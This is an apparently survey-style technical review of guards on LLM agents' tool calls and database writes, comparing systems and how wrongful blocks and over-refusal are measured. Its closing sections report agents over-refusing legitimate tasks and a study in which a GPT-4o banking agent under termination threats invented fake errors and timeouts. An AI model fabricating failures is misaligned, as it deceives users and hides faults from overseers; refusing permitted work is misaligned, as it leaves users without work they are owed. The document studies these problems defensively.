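Failing closed had a much smaller effect here. LeanGuard blocked 5,792 DTap calls because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, and 835 were market orders for stock, whose cost is not known in advance. Uncertainty about a call's effects was the first obstacle in only 67 of the 1,918 lost tasks. It might matter more if the agent had permission to write, because the missing grants blocked many tasks before any other rule could.

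In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in the agent's reply, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis. None involved a write, and a guard on tool calls cannot prevent harm in a reply.

### Repairing a denied call

Because LeanGuard's rules are also mathematical statements, Lean can search for a similar call that the policy would allow. Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can reduce the call to 40 and prove that the policy allows it. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove is allowed.

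Sankar and colleagues ran this search on the 1,613 policy denials from τ²-bench. Argument values caused only 252 of them, and the search repaired 88 of those (35%), taking a median of 2 milliseconds per denial. In 64 cases the repair sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

Changing a call's arguments cannot fix it if the agent made the call too early. In 298 denials, the agent first had to take another step, such as authenticating the customer. In another 185, it first needed the customer's approval.

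The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but the customer may not want it. For example, someone who asked for store credit may not accept a refund to a card. The quality of the repair depends on a separate condition, written for each kind of task, that determines which edits preserve the user's intent.

The search ran after the experiments, so no agent received a repaired call. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those, compared with only 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were sensible, but agents that can correct themselves are also more likely to succeed for other reasons.

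### Agent-C: rejecting a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which moves the check into the process that generates the model's output. In its notation, slightly simplified, the rule on orders is:

```
Before(change(order=a), True, read(order=b), a == b)
and not Seq(change(order=a), True, change(order=b), a == b)
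```

The first line requires the agent to read an order before changing it. The second allows the log to contain at most one change to each order. Rules can also use the results of earlier calls and facts from the database, such as who owns the order.

Agent-C translates the rules and the log into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 checks whether any complete session could begin with this log and the proposed call and still satisfy every rule. After event 4 in the earlier example, no such session exists if the proposed call is another change to order 12, because no later event can remove the first change from the log.

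With an open-weight model, generation works like this:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time, and Agent-C discards any argument of the wrong type.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the database and asks Z3 whether the call is allowed.
4. If not, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool name and the model tries again.

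If the attempts run out, Agent-C runs no tool and adds an error message to the log for the model's next turn. Commercial providers usually don't expose the token probabilities this method needs, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole response and sends the prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a call returned by this procedure keeps the log consistent with the rules. They assume that no other process changes the tools' data, so the proof does not cover the races that ShiftGuard tested.

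Agent-C also handles consent less strictly than LeanGuard. It adds a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent must call before it changes the database. The rule can verify that the agent made this call, but not that the customer agreed. In LeanGuard, the model cannot create a confirmation by claiming that one exists.

### Agent-C's results and what they leave out

The tests used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and 17 adversarial tasks for each domain. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every run, and none completed a harmful task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 5 of the 17 harmful retail tasks (29.4%).

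Agent-C also raised what the paper calls utility in most of the comparisons. This table covers the ordinary tasks:

| Model and domain | Rules followed, no guard | Utility, no guard | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
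| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

However, utility here counts a task only if the agent completed it and followed every rule. An unguarded agent that exchanged the right item but skipped authentication scores zero. This is a reasonable measure of safe work, but it does not show how many tasks the guard prevented agents from completing. Claude broke a rule in 7.0% of the unguarded retail runs. If it completed the task in all of those runs, its success rate ignoring rule violations was 83.5%, and Agent-C lowered that rate by 3 points. If it completed the task in none of them, Agent-C raised the rate by 4 points. Kamath and colleagues do not report in how many of those runs Claude completed the task.

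The slowdown is clearer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard and 409 with the rule-based guard AgentSpec. AgentSpec also had slightly higher utility on the airline tasks (38.7%), though agents using it still broke a rule in about a fifth of them.

Perfect compliance also depends on what the rules require. In one test, Claude wrote the retail rules from the policy document, and agents scored the same as with the hand-written rules. One of Claude's rules, as printed in the paper, joins six Before conditions with "or", each for a different tool. A Before condition is true if the agent never uses its tool, so the combined condition holds if any of the six tools goes unused, which makes it almost meaningless. The paper calls the rule correct and notes that rules for other tools cover the same checks, which would explain why the scores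 did not drop.

### Checking after generation or constraining it

Agent-C and LeanGuard differ less than their descriptions suggest. Agent-C checks argument types as the model writes a call, but its published algorithm checks the rules on order only once the call is complete. Both systems therefore check a finished call before it runs, and they differ mainly in what happens to a rejected call.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two approaches by running Qwen3-8B with both versions of Agent-C. When Agent-C went back to the tool name, utility was 42.1% in retail tasks and 39.3% in airline tasks, compared with 36.5% and 36.7% when it sent the whole prompt again. The model also produced 40% less output in retail tasks and 54% less in airline tasks. Constraining generation may therefore have helped agents finish tasks, but it did not make the writes any safer, since compliance was 100% with both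 versions.

A check at the tool works with any model and can cover every agent that uses the tool, which is an advantage for shared databases. Agent-C protects the data only from agents whose generation it controls, so an operator who uses it to save tokens would still need a guard at the tool or in the database to block invalid writes from other sources.

Both methods can also leave an agent stuck if they reject a call without indicating what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a guard that also recommends a permitted next step. The guard can put the recommendation in the tool's reply or, if it has access to the model's token probabilities, make the recommended calls more likely as the model writes.

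MENTOR also handles duties an agent has yet to fulfill. LeanGuard's operators refer only to the past, so they can stop a premature change but cannot require a later one. Agent-C can require an agent to close every file it opens, and it checks this when the agent tries to finish. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error. MENTOR instead prevents the agent from finishing while a duty remains. It also works out in advance which calls could lead to a dead end, treating the agent and its environment as opponents in a game. Agent-C, by contrast, allows a call if some acceptable continuation exists, even one that depends on a result the tool may never return.

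## Checking the resulting state before it becomes permanent

A guard that checks a tool call before it runs can miss side effects. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an approved invoice update set off a trigger that added an unapproved notification. Their system, EffectMatch, runs the write provisionally, collects everything that changed, and commits only if the changes match what the application approved.

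### How EffectMatch checks an outcome

For the invoice, the process on PostgreSQL has five steps:

1. The application states the approved outcome A before execution. Here A contains one change, the status of invoice 4711 going from pending to paid. Everything else in the registered tables must stay the same.
2. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If someone has blocklisted the vendor since the approval, the write does not start.
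3. It locks the registered tables, reads their contents and runs the agent's SQL in a transaction that it keeps open. Recording triggers log every write to those tables, including writes by other triggers.
4. It assembles the observed outcome E from the log and compares it with A. The invoice produces E = A ⊎ {insert notification(4711)}, where ⊎ adds items to a collection and keeps duplicates.
5. If E equals A, EffectMatch checks the database's configuration again and commits. Otherwise it rolls back both writes and stores the rejection, so that later tasks do not treat the invoice as paid.

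EffectMatch also rejects the write if it cannot establish that E is complete. The comparison can cover just the number of writes to each table, or the written values as well. Counts alone would not distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one customer's name.

This comparison can separate harmful writes from legitimate ones even when their requests look the same, which no judge of requests alone can do. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, with a hidden side effect in one case of each pair. GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only the requests, allowed 8 of the 38 legitimate writes and stopped 30 of the 38 harmful ones. Because a reviewer with the same information cannot tell the cases in a pair apart, one that allows x legitimate writes can stop at most 38 − x harmful ones. The comparison after execution got all 76 cases right.

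### What the tests show about wrongful blocks

In the main tests, the researchers replayed fixed operations and introduced faults such as a missing write, a duplicate or a changed value.

| Test set | Correct results saved in fault-free runs | Wrong results blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 |
| 12 business tasks | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 |
| 206 business tasks | 618 of 618 | 492 of 492 |

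Direct execution saved every wrong result. On the database tasks, an AgentSpec rule that checked the SQL but not the triggers' effects also allowed every wrong result to be saved.

Checking the final state rather than the individual steps can avoid blocking correct work. In the largest test, EffectMatch kept 21 correct results that a simpler guard withheld. The simpler guard discarded the work after any tool error, even when the agent's recorded run had recovered from it. In the 12-task test, EffectMatch also committed 27 runs in which a duplicated call had made no difference to the final state.

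The perfect score on 206 tasks is weak evidence. The approved outcome for each task was the saved result of an earlier clean run, so another clean replay should match it. The approvals for the 12 business tasks are more informative because the researchers derived them from the requests and the initial data. But they wrote these approvals by hand and chose tasks whose requests determined the answer. Even so, one of the three database tasks was ambiguous. Its detailed instructions implied nine employees, but its last sentence gave the number as ten. The researchers chose nine, and a guard set to require ten would have blocked their answer.

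Live agents produced the right result in all 54 runs with EffectMatch, but only 51 results were saved at first. In the other three, the agent did not call the tool that ended the task, so the correct changes stayed in the private copy. When the software was changed to run the check automatically at the end, three new runs succeeded. The comparison also had to tolerate harmless differences, such as a new ID for an item in a shopping cart.

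EffectMatch's overhead was about 1 millisecond for business tasks in a local simulator. For one PostgreSQL operation, certifying that no unmonitored route was open raised the median time from 13.3 to 29.1 milliseconds. Other writers may be delayed longer, since EffectMatch holds its table locks until commit or rollback. The database tasks used 11 to 13 registered tables, including some that the tasks did not need to change.

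### A transfer that is invalid halfway

Checking the result also matters for ordinary constraints when an operation takes several writes. Suppose two accounts hold £600 and £400, and their balances must always total £1,000. An agent moves £100 from the first to the second:

| Step | Account 1 | Account 2 | Total | Check after each write | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £600 | £400 | £1,000 | | |
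| Take £100 from account 1 | £500 | £400 | £900 | Blocks | Not yet run |
| Add £100 to account 2 | £500 | £500 | £1,000 | Never reached | Passes |

The first check makes every transfer impossible. Reversing the steps does not help, because the total would then rise to £1,100. The check at the end allows the transfer and still catches a mistake, such as adding £10 instead of £100.

In PostgreSQL, a designer can write the rule as a deferred constraint trigger:

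```sql
CREATE FUNCTION check_total() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  IF (SELECT SUM(balance) FROM account) IS DISTINCT FROM 1000 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'the balances do not total 1000';
  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE CONSTRAINT TRIGGER balance_rule
  AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON account
  DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION check_total();

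BEGIN;
UPDATE account SET balance = balance - 100 WHERE id = 1;
UPDATE account SET balance = balance + 100 WHERE id = 2;
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
COMMIT;
```

The SET CONSTRAINTS line runs the deferred checks before commit. EffectMatch issues the same command after the agent's last write, so that the comparison includes any changes the deferred triggers make. Issuing it between the two updates would wrongly block the transaction again.

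A constraint describes every acceptable state, so the balance rule would accept a transfer to the wrong account as long as that account counts toward the total. EffectMatch would reject the transfer if the approval named the right account, because an approved outcome describes the one state that this task should produce.

As with Oracle's department rule, deferral works only if both updates are in one transaction, so it does not help an agent that commits each update in a separate tool call. A single `transfer` tool that performs both updates solves this for a known operation. When the agent composes its own steps, the first write has to be held somewhere until the second is ready. An open database transaction could hold it, but would keep its locks throughout the model call.

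### Cordon's semantic transactions

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's changes outside the live data until the whole task is ready to check. It treats the task's tool calls as one unit, called a semantic transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar unit, which commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every required invariant.

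Cordon works in three phases. During preparation, it applies file changes to a shadow copy that the agent can read back, and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results influenced later steps, much as Data Flow Control traces rows. During validation, it checks all of this together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the system's policy. Finally, it either copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox, or discards both.

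In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each call looks reasonable on its own. Cordon traces the message back to the key and blocks it if the agent isn't authorized to send such material to that channel. It treats the summary as derived from a secret even if the summary omits the key, so Cordon could also block a harmless message until someone approves it.

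The main test used 45 risky workflows. The unguarded agent completed the unsafe action in all of them, and Cordon stopped every one. Adapters that Chen and colleagues built to stand in for existing kinds of defense stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 too late. Because these were stand-ins, and each kind of defense seems to have faced only five cases, the 14 is not the score of any real product. Since all 45 workflows were unsafe by design, a system that stopped everything would also have scored 45.

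There is less evidence on how Cordon affects legitimate work. On a subset of τ-bench, the success rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference that Chen and colleagues attribute to chance. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate was 100% both with and without Cordon. These results suggest that Cordon rarely interferes with routine tasks, but they do not show how often its rules block a legitimate change that resembles a risky one.

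Average task time in the risky workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every flagged action. It fell to 23.6 seconds when Cordon rejected them, partly because some runs ended early. Rolling back took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials.

The prototype's shadow copy covers files, not database rows. If an agent sent the transfer to a live database, Cordon would have to either hold the SQL in its outbox, which would prevent the agent from reading back the new balances, or use a database that can keep a separate copy.

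### Working on a branch

Such a copy is called a branch. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting agents explore on branches, where they can change data without affecting anyone else. The database usually shares unchanged data between the branch and the original and copies only what the agent modifies. Unlike a transaction, a branch can stay open for hours without holding locks on the live tables. The agent could debit one account, wait for a person's answer and credit the other, while everyone else continued to see balances of £600 and £400.

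The branch protects the live data only if something checks it before the merge, the step that applies its changes to the main version. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example program for a lakehouse, which stores large analytical tables as files. The program merges an agent's branch only if its run succeeded and a verification function passed. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) defines this verifier as a function that takes a branch and returns true or false. It could run the balance rule, compare row counts or test anything else that a query can express. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), a person gives the final confirmation after the verifier passes the branch.

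GitLake also prevents a larger version of the half-finished transfer. Suppose a program updates three tables, each computed from the previous one, and fails after the first. Every table is valid by itself, but together they mix new and old data. GitLake runs the program on a temporary branch and publishes either all three tables at once or none of them.

Sheng and colleagues used Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model for counterexamples, to find a gap in this protection. After a failure, GitLake keeps the temporary branch so people can investigate. Another agent can create a new branch from it and later merge the new branch, which brings the half-finished tables into the main version. For complete mediation, a verifier has to check every merge into the main version, including merges from branches whose last run succeeded.

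### When others write before the merge

Sheng and colleagues report only about ten merge conflicts per 100,000 attempts in GitLake. Code generates GitLake's tables, so conflicts arise only when two people or agents change the same code at the same time. The rate would probably be far higher in an ordinary business database where many agents edit customer rows.

A merge without a conflict can still break a constraint through write skew. Suppose instructor 7 has four advisees and the limit is five. If two agents on separate branches each assign her a different new advisee, both branches pass the check and merge cleanly, but she ends up with six. On branches, the two writes can be hours apart instead of milliseconds.

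The guard therefore has to check the merged result, and no other write may happen between that check and publication. This again requires a lock or its equivalent, but only briefly at the end. If the merged result fails the check, the agent has to redo work that was correct when it started.

A conflict in the same row is easier to detect. If two branches both withdraw money from account 1, keeping one branch's balance loses the other branch's withdrawal. The total is then too high, so checking the balance rule reveals the error.

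*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared several databases that support branches and found that only Dolt, which borrows its design from the version-control tool Git, fully supported both merging branches and listing their differences. Neon, a cloud version of PostgreSQL, cannot merge branches, so someone who has checked a branch there must apply the changes to the main database again, as a new write that needs its own check.

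### The cost of copies

According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

In the *BranchBench* tests, Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system finished all five workloads within two hours. In a 1,000-step search, Neon completed 3% before reaching its limit on concurrent branches, and Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version completed 17%.

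These workloads are much more demanding than checking a write. Some of them keep hundreds of branches open at once, while a guard needs only one branch per task and can delete it after the merge. GitLake creates 95% of branches within about 80 milliseconds, which is very short compared with a model call. No other users wrote to the database during the *BranchBench* tests, so the results do not include the overhead of repeating failed merges.

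A database branch may not be enough if the agent keeps state elsewhere. For example, a Python program may still have the old table layout in memory after the agent switches branches. Ang, Huang and colleagues are developing a tool that copies the files and running programs too. In an early test, copying 1 GB of files and memory took 1.46 seconds.

### Emails and payments

None of these methods can retract an email. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that can release a flight hold for a refund and cancel a hotel for a fee, but cannot recall the confirmation message. An email sent while the agent is working on a branch still reaches its recipient.

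Cordon's outbox handles the email well, since the agent seldom needs a reply before it continues. A payment is harder to postpone if the next step needs the bank's reference number. Cordon also commits local changes and releases external actions separately, so the files could record a payment that the bank then declines. If the bank's reply gets lost, Cordon resends the payment only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

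EffectMatch has a weaker procedure for services that cannot hold a change for inspection. Where it controls the only route to the service, it builds the request from the approved outcome, so the agent cannot add anything. It then reads the result back. In a test on GitHub, someone else's change to an issue's title produced a mismatch in all 40 runs. EffectMatch stopped the follow-up work each time, but the wrong title stayed in place.

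Software for agents often lacks a basic undo function. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

A verifier on a branch can test only the conditions it contains. If no condition forbids transfers to closed accounts, a transfer to one still satisfies the balance rule, and the branch merges.

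EffectMatch is better protected against such omissions because it rejects any change in the registered tables that the approval does not list. Nobody had to foresee the notification in the invoice example. But if a company added a legitimate audit trigger, every payment would produce an extra row, and EffectMatch would wrongly block all payments until someone updated its configuration and the approvals.

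Agents might help find missing rules by studying the data. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments*, a table called ActivityHistory appears to list sales activities but records changes to other tables. An agent could discover this from sample rows and save it for later tasks. But a rule inferred this way could be wrong, so it would need testing before it blocked anything.

A person reviewing the differences before a merge may notice the closed account even without a rule. But Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck, because agents can produce branches faster than people can review them.

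## Measuring wrongful blocks and over-refusal

Guard developers report wrongful blocks as a share of very different totals, so percentages from two papers are often not comparable. A guard can also make a task fail with only a few blocks, or block many actions while most tasks still succeed.

### What to divide by

Suppose a test sends a guard N write actions, L of them legitimate. The guard blocks B actions, W of them legitimate. An agent also attempts T legitimate tasks. It meets at least one wrongful block in T_w of these tasks and completes T_c of the T.

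| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks per legitimate write | W / L |
| Wrongful blocks per decision | W / N |
| Share of blocks that are wrongful | W / B |
| Share of legitimate tasks with a wrongful block | T_w / T |
| Benign utility | T_c / T |
| Repeated success (pass^k), for a task with c successes in n runs | C(c,k) / C(n,k), averaged over tasks |

One ShiftGuard result shows how far the first three can differ. In the forced races, the version guard, which blocks whenever the agent's row has changed, wrongly blocked 1,280 writes. The data that Zheng and colleagues report allow four different percentages:

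| Denominator | Number | Wrongful blocks as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless races | 1,600 | 80.0% |
| All legitimate writes, including those with no race | 1,920 | 66.7% |
| All blocks | 2,880 | 44.4% |
| All decisions | 3,520 | 36.4% |

The last figure is low because its denominator includes 1,600 dangerous races, in which a wrongful block is impossible. Adding another 1,600 would have lowered it to 25.0% with the same guard. Dividing by legitimate writes avoids this problem, but the result still depends on how often races occur in the test. If only 1% of a company's legitimate writes raced with a harmless change, and 80% of those changes touched the same row, the version guard would block 0.8% of legitimate writes.

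Even a low rate of wrongful blocks per write adds up over a task. If a guard wrongly blocks each legitimate write with probability q, independently of the others, a task with m writes has at least one wrongful block with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. For q = 1% and ten writes, this is 9.6%. If every such block made the task fail, an otherwise perfect agent would succeed on all four of four attempts only 67% of the time.

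Real agents sometimes recover from a block, and they also fail for unrelated reasons. In 48 runs of the NOMOS banking test without an attack, the guard refused three calls, while the number of successful runs fell by four. Benign utility measures the full effect on users, but it doesn't show whether a failure was caused by the guard, the model's caution or its inability to do the task.

### AgentBoundary: matched tasks that differ in permission

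*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes with families of four tasks. Tasks in a family share the same tools and nearly the same workflow, but differ in whether the request sounds risky and whether the action is permitted.

| Task | Sounds risky | Permitted | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-benign | No | Yes | Complete it |
| Hard-benign | Yes | Yes | Complete it |
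| Covert-malicious | No | No | Stop |
| Harmful-source | Yes | No | Stop |

In a database, a hard-benign task might be a request to wipe a customer table that is actually a test copy. The covert-malicious version might describe the same operation as routine cleanup but target the live table. An agent that reacts only to alarming words will refuse the first and carry out the second. Such pairs are counterfactual because they show what the agent would have done if the permission had been different.

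Each family began with a harmful task, from which a language model wrote the other three tasks. A second step checked the set and sent faulty tasks back for revision. People then reviewed 2,787 families, and the checks on their construction passed in 97.0% to 99.7% of cases. The evaluation used 1,000 of these families (4,000 tasks), 14 models and three agent frameworks.

| System | Hard-benign tasks completed | Covert-malicious tasks handled safely |
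|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

Yang and colleagues count a failed legitimate task as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step while a safe way to finish remained. The completion rates above also reflect ordinary mistakes, so GPT-5.5 over-refused at most 71.3% of the hard-benign tasks.

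Refusal seems to explain most of the ordinary Qwen model's failures. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the hard-benign tasks, so the ordinary version could probably have done most of them too. SmolLM3-3B seems to have failed mainly because it is a weak model. It handled only 2.6% of tasks correctly across all four kinds, even though a safe refusal counts as correct for the two harmful kinds.

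The effect of adding GuardAgent, which generates a program to check the agent's tool calls, depended on the model. With GPT-5.5, it lowered completion of hard-benign tasks from 28.7% to 18.2% and raised safe handling of covert-malicious tasks only from 99.5% to 99.9%, because the model already handled nearly all of them safely. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, safe handling rose from 91.2% to 98.9% and completion barely changed.

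Yang and colleagues' remedy rewrites the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. It raised completion of hard-benign tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points across ten systems. For GPT-5.5, completion of these tasks doubled to 57.8%, but safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

A language model also scored the runs from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Its helpfulness scores were within one point of a person's in 91.0% of comparisons, but scores that close can still disagree on whether a run passed, since 1 is a fail and 2 is a pass. About half of the families concern cybercrime, and the others cover subjects such as fraud, drugs and harassment, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would refuse to assign an advisor.

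For routine database work, the model may refuse too rarely. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that agents mostly err by taking too much authority, citing a finding that they abstain in under 1.5% of cases. In the main ShiftGuard proposals, Qwen and Gemma never declined to write. These results are compatible with AgentBoundary's if models respond more to alarming language than to facts in the data. If so, most over-refusal in routine database work would come from the guard.

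### Why formal monitors fired on 29.3% of benign runs

Zheng and colleagues compare their wrongful blocks with the false alarms in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. That study checked recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o against five general rules. Each rule required approval before one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out or changing a setting. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 runs without an attack, or 29.3% (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The rules fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks.

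Many of the false alarms occurred because the recorded AgentDojo runs had no user available to approve actions, so the approval condition was never true and any action of a listed type set off a rule. Payments set off a rule in 16 benign runs, data sending in 13, settings changes in 8 and deletions in 5, with some runs setting off several rules. The rules fired in 79.2% of benign runs in banking, where legitimate tasks often involve payments, compared with 11.1% in travel.

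When the payment rule used more of the recorded history, firing only for payees who had not appeared in the account data, its false alarms in banking fell from 11 to 6 of 25 benign runs. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

The 29.3% also depends on how the researchers classified the tools, which they did by matching words in tool names. An early version treated the "ack" in "slack" as an acknowledgement, which counted as approval. After they fixed such errors, other reasonable classifications still gave rates from 26.0% to 43.9%.

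The rules might cause fewer false alarms where users can answer. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. Like the NOMOS replay, the study used fixed recordings, so it counted the runs in which a guard would have intervened, not the tasks that would have failed. The researchers consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking.

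### OSGuard: allowed actions on a desktop

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested language models as guards for agents that operate a desktop computer. The guard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The benchmark includes 49 actions from ordinary task runs, all of which human annotators labeled as allowed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview blocked none of them, GPT 5.1 blocked 6 (12.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 13 (26.5%).

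These rates are per action, and desktop tasks take many actions. If GPT 5.1's errors were independent, 69% of nine-action tasks would have at least one wrongful block.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran 45 complete tasks with an added hazard, such as an existing file that the agent might overwrite. Safe success was 62.2% both with and without the Gemini guard, because one unsafe run became a safe success and one previously successful run was halted. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 with the guard. The halted run is not necessarily a wrongful block, because the agent may have proposed something different when the guard was on.

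Of the evaluations in this section, only ShiftGuard's wrote to a live database. AgentBoundary simulated state and used a language model to generate the tools' results. The monitor study executed nothing, and OSGuard's full tasks changed files, documents and settings. The rates from the other three are therefore better evidence about how over-refusal arises than about how often a database guard will cause it.

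### What zero wrongful blocks can show

ShiftGuard's predicate guard, which tests the declared safety conditions at the moment of writing, blocked none of the 1,600 harmless races. This doesn't show that its true rate is zero. If the rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no wrongful block in n trials would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

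```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

For 1,600 trials, the bound is about 0.19%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 legitimate writes a day could still see up to 19 wrongful blocks daily.

The trials were not independent, however. Zheng and colleagues combined 16 operations with five kinds of harmless change and ran each combination 20 times from a script. If a guard handles one such race correctly, it will almost certainly handle its repetitions correctly too. The bound depends heavily on what counts as new evidence:

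| Independent unit | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| Each combination of operation and change | 80 | 3.7% |
| Each operation | 16 | 17% |

Even the 17% is valid only if the operations are a random sample of those a company would use, but the researchers chose them. Zheng and colleagues sensibly report their zeros as plain counts, because the resampling they use to calculate other intervals can only produce zeros from a set of zeros. Their definitions also make a zero almost certain for this guard, so the result is weak evidence about wrongful blocks in deployment.

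The same formula applies to smaller tests. Gemini's zero blocks in 49 allowed desktop actions are consistent with a true wrongful-block rate of up to 5.9%, even if the actions were independent. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent legitimate writes without a wrongful block.

### Retries, abandoned tasks and invented errors

A blocked write may do less harm than the retries that follow it. An agent may send the same call again, as agents did in LeanGuard's tests, and each retry uses time and model calls and adds to the count of blocks. Counting distinct blocked actions gives a better idea of how much work the guard obstructed, while counting all blocked calls measures the extra load.

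*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that refusal is the wrong basis for agent safety, partly because it leaves the user to finish the task some other way. The safe course is usually to complete the task within a narrower scope. Wrongful blocks also do more harm when the system gives up quickly. In OSGuard, a run ended if the guard rejected three proposals in a row from the same screen. Under that rule, a wrongful block that the agent can't work around makes the whole task fail and wastes any steps the agent had completed.

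An agent may also hide the reason for a failure. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied this at J.P. Morgan in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* after a deployment test in which a user threatened a GPT-4o banking agent with termination. The agent produced three fake Python errors, then resumed normal service when the user changed the subject to a one-time password.

In the experiments, GPT-4o played bank staff in simulated conversations. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer who wanted a step that a fixed workflow prohibited. The researchers gradually removed the agent's honest options. At higher levels, for example, the agent could no longer admit to being an AI, cite company policy or retract an earlier claim.

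| Pressure level | Turns | Turns with fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3, honest ways out remain | 360 | 0 |
| 4, warnings about revealing data | 60 | 0 |
| 5, data removed and the agent must stay in character (long sessions) | 240 | 14 |
| 7, no honest way out (long sessions) | 240 | 71 |

The last two rows come from eight sessions of 60 turns each, four per level. The agent fabricated in six of the eight, starting between turns 11 and 32. It invented error codes, timeouts and delays between bank systems. In some trials, the researchers gave the agent the correct data after it had fabricated several times, and it ignored the data. However, they ran each condition only once.

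Rodríguez and colleagues call the behavior spontaneous, which is too strong for the higher levels. Level 2 already permitted "plausible explanations", level 3 hinted at the strategy, and level 7 included examples and fragments of error messages. By design, fabrication was the only response at level 7 that satisfied every rule. The count may, however, be too low at level 4, where the agent cited "audit restrictions" that were not in its prompt. The study tested one older model and no database writes, so it can't show how often a blocked write would lead to a false explanation.

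Wrongful blocks could escape measurement if the agent misreports why a write failed. For example, if a guard refuses a legitimate write and the agent tells the registrar that the system has timed out, the registrar will report an outage and nobody will review the rule. An operator could check for this by comparing the agent's messages with the guard's log. Letting the agent say that a rule stopped it also seems wise. GPT-4o did not fabricate when it had honest alternatives, although it sometimes used them to reveal data it should have kept private.

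### Who decides that a write was legitimate?

Every rate of wrongful blocks depends on a judgment about which writes should have gone through. In ShiftGuard, the declared safety conditions largely determined that judgment. In OSGuard, human annotators made it with exactly the same information as the guard. This makes the comparison fair, but the labels will not reflect facts that the guard lacked.

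An example in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, shows why the source of the label matters. A user asks an agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and says that management has already approved it. The system contains no active approval, so the benchmark treats sending the report as unsafe. This rule is sensible because anyone could claim to have approval. But if a manager had approved the request in a meeting and nobody had recorded it, the company would consider the block wrongful.

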